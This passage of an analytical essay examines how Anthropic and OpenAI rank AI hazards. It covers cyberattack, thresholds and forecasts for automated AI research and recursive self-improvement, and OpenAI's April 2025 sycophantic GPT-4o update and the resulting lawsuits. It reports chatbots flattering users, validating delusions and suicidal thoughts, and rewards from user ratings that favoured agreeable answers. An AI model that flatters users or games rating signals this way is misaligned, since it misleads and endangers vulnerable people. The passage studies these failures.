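The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it "odd, even now" that Anthropic leaves cyberattack out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with the threat in practice. He also worries that people who choose a few example threats come to treat them as the only ones that matter.

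The strength of the severity argument depends on whether Anthropic is comparing expected damage or only the worst outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a biological attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people, while a cyberattack has a 10% chance and would do $20 billion of damage. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, the expected damage is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $5 million = $5 billion for the biological attack and 0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion for the cyberattack. If AI triples the chance of the cyberattack to 30%, its expected damage rises to $6 billion, which is more than that of the biological attack.

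That change would not affect a ranking of the worst outcomes, because $20 billion of damage does not destabilise the world, however often it happens. Anthropic's first criterion refers to expected damage, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harm hackers are likely to do. The omission makes sense under that definition but is harder to justify under the criterion alone.

The criterion about early warning also favours Anthropic's ranking to some extent. Hackers make many small attacks, which investigators can study before a large one comes, while the first sign of a biological attack may be an epidemic. Zero-days are an exception, because defenders cannot see an attack coming through a flaw they do not know about. The related question of whether work on one threat helps with others favours OpenAI's ranking. A model that is good at hacking puts other safeguards at risk,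 because it could help someone steal a model's weights and run it without Anthropic's classifiers, including those that block help with biological weapons.

Anthropic's best defence is that it acted against cyberattacks even though it did not list them. It banned attackers' accounts and published their methods, blocked requests such as writing ransomware, and set up a verification programme for legitimate security workers. It also withheld its strongest hacking model from the public four months before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. Mowshowitz expects both companies to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically has not.

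So the omission does not seem to have left the public less protected in 2026. Anthropic's ranking is defensible as a judgement about which hazard could do the most harm, but it was a poor guide to which would need action first, since within six weeks the company had to withhold a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's list was a better guide to this, and its threshold specified in advance what evidence staff should look for and when they should slow down.

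The companies now differ mostly in accountability. Anthropic has published no overall estimate of the risk that its models will enable a catastrophic cyberattack, so outside reviewers have no rating to dispute. It also did not base its decision to restrict Mythos 5 on any threshold in its policy. If a rival released an equally capable model, Anthropic could lift the restrictions without breaching a threshold. In the same situation, OpenAI would first have to show that its safeguards were sufficient or change its framework, which it announced in August it would revise.

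## Automated AI research: acting on forecasts when tests run out

Anthropic and OpenAI ranked cyberattack differently, but both have thresholds for automated AI research. The fear is *recursive self-improvement*, in which models do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up, and each better model then speeds it up again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company tests for AI research before energy, robotics or weapons development because faster progress in AI could quickly bring on the threats in those other fields, and because AI research is easier to assess. Ease of assessment therefore influences Anthropic's choice of tests, although it isn't one of the company's criteria for priority threats.

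A company that waits for a test to confirm this hazard may have little time to respond, because each new model would arrive sooner than the last. It needs a forecast instead, which it can get by extending a measured trend or by asking forecasters.

### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the *50% task-completion time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. If a model succeeds at nine in ten tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours, and one in ten of those that take a day, its time horizon is two hours, however long the model takes.

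METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. By this measure, the horizons of recent models have doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. The analysis *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute spending.

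A forecast depends heavily on which rate the forecaster extends. Going from an eight-hour task to a month's work (about 170 hours) takes about 4.4 doublings, which would take 31 months at seven months per doubling but 15 months at 3.5. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that AI agents might match human researchers on challenging, months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold.

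The measure is a limited guide to research ability. A model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, and the tasks are more clearly defined than most research. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, nobody can say how long its horizon is, so the trend can't be followed further without new tasks. METR has to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each new one. It describes the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

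### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can predict when models will gain a capability without a long series of test scores, and Google DeepMind used them early. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (much the same as self-replication), and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on such tests, and most of the predicted dates were in the second half of the 2020s.

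For two of the four areas, later results fit the early part of that period. In April 2025, the best model in the RepliBench study could do most of the component tasks of self-replication at least some of the time, and in 2026 models broke into real companies' systems. Neither result comes from Google DeepMind's own tests, so the comparison is rough, and a forecast spanning several years is easy to get right. Still, these forecasters did better than those who were about five years late on the virology test.

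### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic has changed its definition of dangerous research automation several times.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research work, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
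| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |

In the early versions, the threshold depended on what a model could do, which someone could at least try to test. By 2026, one of the two ways to meet it depended on how fast AI was improving, which no test of a single model can show.

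Anthropic considers the rate of AI progress doubled when AI advances as much in one year as it normally would in two. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The two latest definitions give different results if progress would be slowing without AI's help. Suppose AI used to improve ninefold a year and still does, but would now improve only threefold a year without AI's help. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold is met, because one year's progress with AI's help would take two years without it. Under version 3.4 it isn't, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic also made the requirement for future acceleration stricter. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration,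 but by July greater acceleration had to seem likely.

Anthropic did this because it wanted to detect the start of dangerous self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue. That makes sense if speed is the only concern, but in the example AI is already responsible for half of all progress, which makes the work harder for people to supervise whether or not the pace rises. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

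The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that Anthropic assessed in its August report. Four months later Anthropic declared the stricter threshold met, so the new wording had not put it out of reach, though an outsider might suspect that was the aim.

### What Anthropic used when its tests stopped working

In November 2025, METR's Hjalmar Wijk pointed out that Anthropic considered all its tests of AI research ability close to saturation and had little evidence to rule out a dramatic speed-up soon (quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong). By August 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that its most concrete task tests no longer registered gains.

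One substitute was to ask staff how much faster AI made them. Among the heaviest users in the results Wijk discussed, the median answer was twice as fast and the mean was more than three times as fast. Wijk suspected these figures were inflated, with good reason. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

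In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

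The arithmetic in the public statement was defensible, but the statement gave a misleading impression of how far away the threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

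METR had unusually good access for that review. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence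 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure for Anthropic near 1.3 or 3.

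Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could explain the data as steady progress with one jump when Mythos arrived. That explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. METR's reasons are among the material Anthropic redacted.

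### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings ninefold progress, so two years of progress in one would be 81-fold. If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold to reach that total. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers have to make three normal years of improvements in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

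Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so if computing for experiments stays the same, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve, though such reports have been unreliable before.

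Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI and concludes that AI's share is below half. If models make researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give those researchers more computing power for experiments, which then causes some of the speed-up. Tadepalli treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so if both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion.

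This criticism doesn't clearly change whether Anthropic met its threshold, because the threshold requires only that the doubling be plausibly and "substantially" due to automation, and a 44% share is arguably substantial. The criticism matters more for what happens next, because Anthropic can't buy computers as quickly as it can run more copies of a model. If Tadepalli is right, limiting computing power for research would also be an effective way to slow the process.

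### Met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November, five days after METR published. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new wording, in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models. It did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models.

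A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first assesses one model and the second covers the company's expectations for its research as a whole. The policy covers both, because progress at double the usual rate counts if Anthropic can "observe or expect" it.

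Cotra thought METR's findings already met the threshold without relying on forecasts. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the confidence interval extends well below two. If Anthropic had waited until the whole interval was above two, the early warning would have come late, because the central estimate would first have had to reach about 2.5, assuming the interval kept the same proportions.

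### Why weak inventors can speed up a laboratory

A model can greatly speed up a laboratory without being a good inventor. Testers might ask a model to invent a training method on its own and find that its method achieves only a tenth of the gain of the best human one. That result would not necessarily contradict METR's estimate, because it would measure what the model can do alone, including coming up with the idea.

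METR measured how fast people and models together improved Anthropic's systems. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: two to choose the idea and eight to write code and run experiments. If AI does the second part eight times as fast, the project takes three weeks. The team is more than three times as productive, even though the AI contributed no ideas.

METR's finding and Anthropic's two statements also concern different things.

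| Source | What it concerns | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How fast people and models together improve Anthropic's systems | About twice the earlier rate |
| Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 | Whether one current model meets the threshold | Not met, with uncertainty |
| Anthropic's prospectus | The pace that the company expects, including from future models | Threshold met |

A model's inventiveness matters more for how far the acceleration can go. In the ten-week example, even infinitely fast engineering would leave two weeks of human thought, so the team could never become more than five times as productive. If models remain poor at choosing ideas, that will eventually limit progress. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of this point. Whether there is such a bottleneck is perhaps the most important open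 question about the hazard, and outsiders have the least evidence on it.

An outside test of inventiveness would not settle the question, because a company can run far more attempts than an outside tester could, use stronger, unreleased models, and have its researchers pick out the few good results.

### How far the forecasts moved

METR's estimate surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either.

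Mowshowitz writes that many people then moved their forecasts earlier, and he puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. Cotra writes that, read naively, METR's findings point to much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

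METR's report and these forecasts all rest largely on data from Anthropic, so a company should not treat them as separate reasons for alarm. If the true speed-up is near 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, much of the reason for the new dates disappears.

Dates that can move so much after one report are more useful for choosing which work can't wait than for setting a detailed schedule. A company that would need eighteen months to secure its models against a hostile state should start if there is a fair chance it will need that security in a year, even if it doesn't know the exact chance. These extrapolations will at least be easy to check, since most of the change they describe should come by the end of 2027.

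### The case for acting early, and who decides

The strongest reason to let expectations count is that safeguards take time. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to run ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep complete logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. If such a project takes a year and the pace of progress has doubled, models will advance as far in that year as they used to in two. A company that started only after observing the doubling would be protecting much more capable models than it had planned for.

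The drawback is that Anthropic doesn't specify how confident it must be, or how far ahead it may look. In August it already considered a factor above two plausible, so on a generous reading of "expect" it could have declared the threshold met then. It could probably also have waited until 2027. Within about three months, its answer went from "not yet" to "may imminently" to "met", while the central estimates moved only from just below two to about two. An outsider can't tell whether new evidence, METR's report or the legal need for accuracy in a prospectus caused the change. The company's incentives don't explain it either, because meeting the threshold brings new obligations and scrutiny but also gives investors a sign that the company's research is accelerating.

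None of the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold involves stopping development. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but it will not commit to doing so unconditionally while rivals continue development. It promises to delay its own work only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

One obligation is to have at least one independent reviewer examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic says that the company has met the threshold but that its newest released model has not. On a strict reading, the rule might not yet apply to any of its released models. This may not matter in practice, because the company promises outside review anyway in its plans for the threshold. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its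 current policy on 2 December.

Review matters because so much of the evidence is secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the hazard is faster AI research, publishing ways to speed it up would make the hazard worse, so Anthropic has a better reason for secrecy than companies usually do. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced them.

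Withheld evidence has supported reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones, and in both cases the public had to trust someone who had seen it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in the spring, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI. It said its most direct evidence was its interviews with the people involved, but that this was also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

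METR is a more trustworthy source than Anthropic alone, since it was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But even with access, METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to piece it together. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

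Anthropic could give up some of its discretion without publishing secrets. It could state the probability and date behind its expectation, so others could later score the forecast. It could also agree in advance to treat the threshold as met whenever an independent reviewer's central estimate reached two. Under that rule, METR's figure of 1.97 would still have fallen just short in August, but the public would have known how close it was.

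## Sycophancy and emotional dependence: harms found after release

Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research largely because of what it expected from future models. OpenAI, by contrast, began testing new releases for *sycophancy* only after a flattering model had reached the public. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of the truth.

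### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

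The problem arose in reinforcement learning, where several reward signals determine which kinds of answer become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

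- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked with the model at length, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

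No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it relied on the results. It later called this the wrong decision.

### Why nobody had built the test

OpenAI already knew about the hazard, so a missing test is only part of the explanation. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and sycophancy was discouraged in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

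Researchers could already measure sycophancy. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots encourage emotional attachment, cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that documented it in many model families. Those methods might have missed some of what went wrong in April, since *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) finds that existing definitions tend to tie sycophancy to factual error. Even so, a crude test would have given the uneasy experts a number to cite. Tests are most useful when a decision is close, and the decision to launch was close enough that such a test might have reversed it.

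This was a failure of ranking as well as testing, because OpenAI ranked sycophancy too low to give it a test that could delay a release. One likely reason is that threat models usually start with an attacker, while here there was none and the person at risk was an ordinary user. OpenAI also admits that it had not focused on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. The increase in this use raised the expected harm of a flattering model even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

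OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions. In the same month as the faulty update, it had made measurability a condition for tracking a catastrophic hazard. It therefore accepts weaker evidence for delaying a launch than for tracking a hazard. This is defensible, since delaying one update is much less demanding than building safeguards for a whole category of hazard, but it also shows that OpenAI can act on a hazard without a good test.

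### The estimates of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Automated score, earlier GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in bad answers since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
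|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. False alarms matter because the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would flag 400,000 people a week, more than half the figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

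The estimates also describe the state of the users, not the effect of the chatbot. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis even if ChatGPT did not exist. The figures show how many people a bad answer could hurt, which is only one part of an estimate of expected harm.

OpenAI already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it has added other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases. The automated scores in the table come from sets of more than 1,000 conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them, so the scores don't represent ordinary use.

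The automated scores improved much more than the clinicians' ratings did. On the mental health conversations, the automated test's failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer bad answers. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. That difference should have made the improvement in the clinicians' ratings larger, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 had already cut poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The results may differ because the two sets of conversations did, or because OpenAI uses the same written guides to train its models and to track their performance, so a model may learn to follow the guides without giving answers a psychiatrist would approve of. Clinicians also agreed with one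 another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such test can be.

### Whether flattery causes the harm

The early evidence was mostly correlational. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people use chatbots more.

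*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chatbot messages to people caught up in delusions. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user, such as by calling an idea the kind that becomes worth billions. They sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. The chatbots took part in these spirals, but such logs can't show how many other people received the same flattery without being harmed.

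Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to test directly whether sycophancy causes delusional spirals. Their simulated user updates beliefs perfectly rationally but doesn't know the chatbot is sycophantic. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and compared the results with those for an impartial chatbot and for one that made things up without being sycophantic. More sycophancy led to more delusional spirals, beyond the effect of invented facts.

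This can happen without a single false statement. Suppose a user thinks a mistaken idea is 60% likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The chatbot picks out five true facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the idea is right than if it is wrong. A user who takes the selection to be impartial doubles the odds five times, to 48 to 1, and is now 98% sure. Preventing chatbots from making things up would not help here. *CoMPASS* reports that in the simulation, warning users about sycophancy was not a sufficient safeguard either.

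The simulation shows a possible mechanism but not how often it operates, because real people have friends, sleep and other sources of information. Experiments with people can provide more direct evidence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary prompt with a more sycophantic one across 30 tasks, and counted a chatbot as sycophantic if it gave more considerations for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even with the ordinary prompt, average ratings for flattery and agreement were above the neutral midpoint. Changing the prompt while keeping the task the same is a good way to isolate the effect of sycophancy, but a single decision is very different from months of attachment to a chatbot.

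Emotional dependence needs its own test, because a company that tested only for sycophancy could miss it. As *CoMPASS* points out, a model can agree with a false mathematical claim without encouraging attachment, or try to form a bond the user never asked for without agreeing with anything false. *CoMPASS* also tests models over several turns, whereas most sycophancy benchmarks use one, and OpenAI lists long conversations among the situations where its safeguards can fall short.

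A test can also be too strict. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* defines a response as sycophantic only if the user's message invites agreement, the model moves towards agreeing, and it gives up independent judgement to do so. A chatbot that acknowledges someone's grief without endorsing a false belief would pass a test based on this definition. A test that penalised all warmth would push companies towards models that are worse for people in distress.

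### The lawsuits

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, notes that the cases arise from GPT-4o in general, so they do not depend on the few days in April 2025. In one case, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT validated a man's belief that his mother was spying on him before he killed her and himself. OpenAI tried and failed to halt a related suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

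Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented harmful products as safe. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Texas became the tenth state on 23 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* summarises its complaint as concerning harmful advice and a chatbot that is addictive to children. The count excludes California, whose separate suit concerns the break-in at Hugging Face.

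OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

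That average gives little information about the users most at risk. If 19 in 20 teenagers spent five minutes a day and one in 20 spent three hours, the average would be 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 180, or just under 14 minutes.

It is still undecided whether OpenAI is legally responsible. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families waiting to find out, among them the parents of a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The complaints give only one side's account, and the plaintiffs in each case must show what the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. Evidence from inside the company may be the most useful for studying how this hazard was ranked. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company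 suppressed safety warnings from its own staff. If a court tested that claim, the public might learn who had ranked this hazard higher, and when.

### Small harms on scales built for large events

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gravely harms one in 100,000 of its weekly users each year. With 800 million users, that is 8,000 people a year. California's law would count none of them towards a catastrophe, because it considers only single incidents. They would meet OpenAI's severity threshold if the company added up separate cases. But the hazard would probably not meet another of OpenAI's five criteria, that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because the company can withdraw a faulty model within days.

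In terms of expected harm, however, a chatbot that caused 1,200 additional deaths a year would match what the first virology panel's estimates implied for a model as good as the best virologists. That would be one death for every thousand people in OpenAI's weekly figure for suicidal planning. Nobody knows whether the true number is close to 1,200, and good answers may also prevent deaths, so it is unclear whether chatbots cause or prevent more deaths overall. But the possible harm is large enough that a company ranking hazards by expected deaths could not dismiss it just because each case is small.

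The MIT panel ranked overreliance on AI near the bottom for severity, even though its experts answered months after the GPT-4o episode. The EU's Code at least makes companies consider public mental health, but a company could drop this risk by arguing that weaker models flatter people too.

There is a good case for leaving such harms out of catastrophe frameworks, which are narrow by design. Anthropic, too, places self-harm and delusion outside its priority threats. A safety team that has to prevent an epidemic may do worse if it also has to prevent flattery. The two kinds of hazard call for different methods, because a company can release a chatbot, watch what happens and reverse a mistake, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but it can't recall a virus. The Model Spec, ordinary product testing and consumer protection law already cover harm to individual users.

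This argument holds only if the other policies can stop a release. In April 2025 they could not reliably do so, because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but no test enforced it. OpenAI's mistake was giving hazards outside its narrow framework a weaker process, not leaving flattery out of the framework. It acknowledged that its reviews of model behaviour were "less robust and formalized" than those for tracked risks. Withdrawing a model also does not help people it has already harmed, and lawsuits usually come after the injury.

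### Ranking by incidents and usage data

OpenAI could probably have ranked this hazard higher before April 2025 without any new benchmark. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some people's delusions before the update made the problem worse, and cites a magazine article and a Reddit thread full of examples. These reports showed a plausible way for flattery to lead to serious harm, but not how often it happened, which the commentary leaves as an open question.

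Usage data can show how common signs of distress are among users. OpenAI produced its October estimates largely by defining those signs, looking for them in real conversations and checking the definitions with clinicians. The classifiers and definitions took work, but OpenAI could have done it without waiting for a scandal. A rough count would have been enough to rank the hazard. If OpenAI had learned early in 2025 that even one in 5,000 of its 500 million users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, that would have been 100,000 people and a strong reason to test how the model answered them.

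OpenAI did use data from users before the April release, but it was misleading, because thumbs-up ratings measure whether people like an answer and people often like flattery. Complaints can mislead too, because someone who believes a chatbot's praise has little reason to complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users found sycophancy irritating rather than harmful, and that only about 0.26% raised concerns about inflated self-importance or a distorted view of themselves. A company that ranked hazards by the number of complaints would therefore fix the gushing opening lines first.

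Incident reports also rise with publicity, so a surge after a news story may reflect the coverage more than the hazard. Reports are most useful for harms that happen often, affect one person at a time, and leave traces in conversations that can be counted. Outsiders could have collected reports in 2025, but only OpenAI had the conversations needed to work out how common the harms were.
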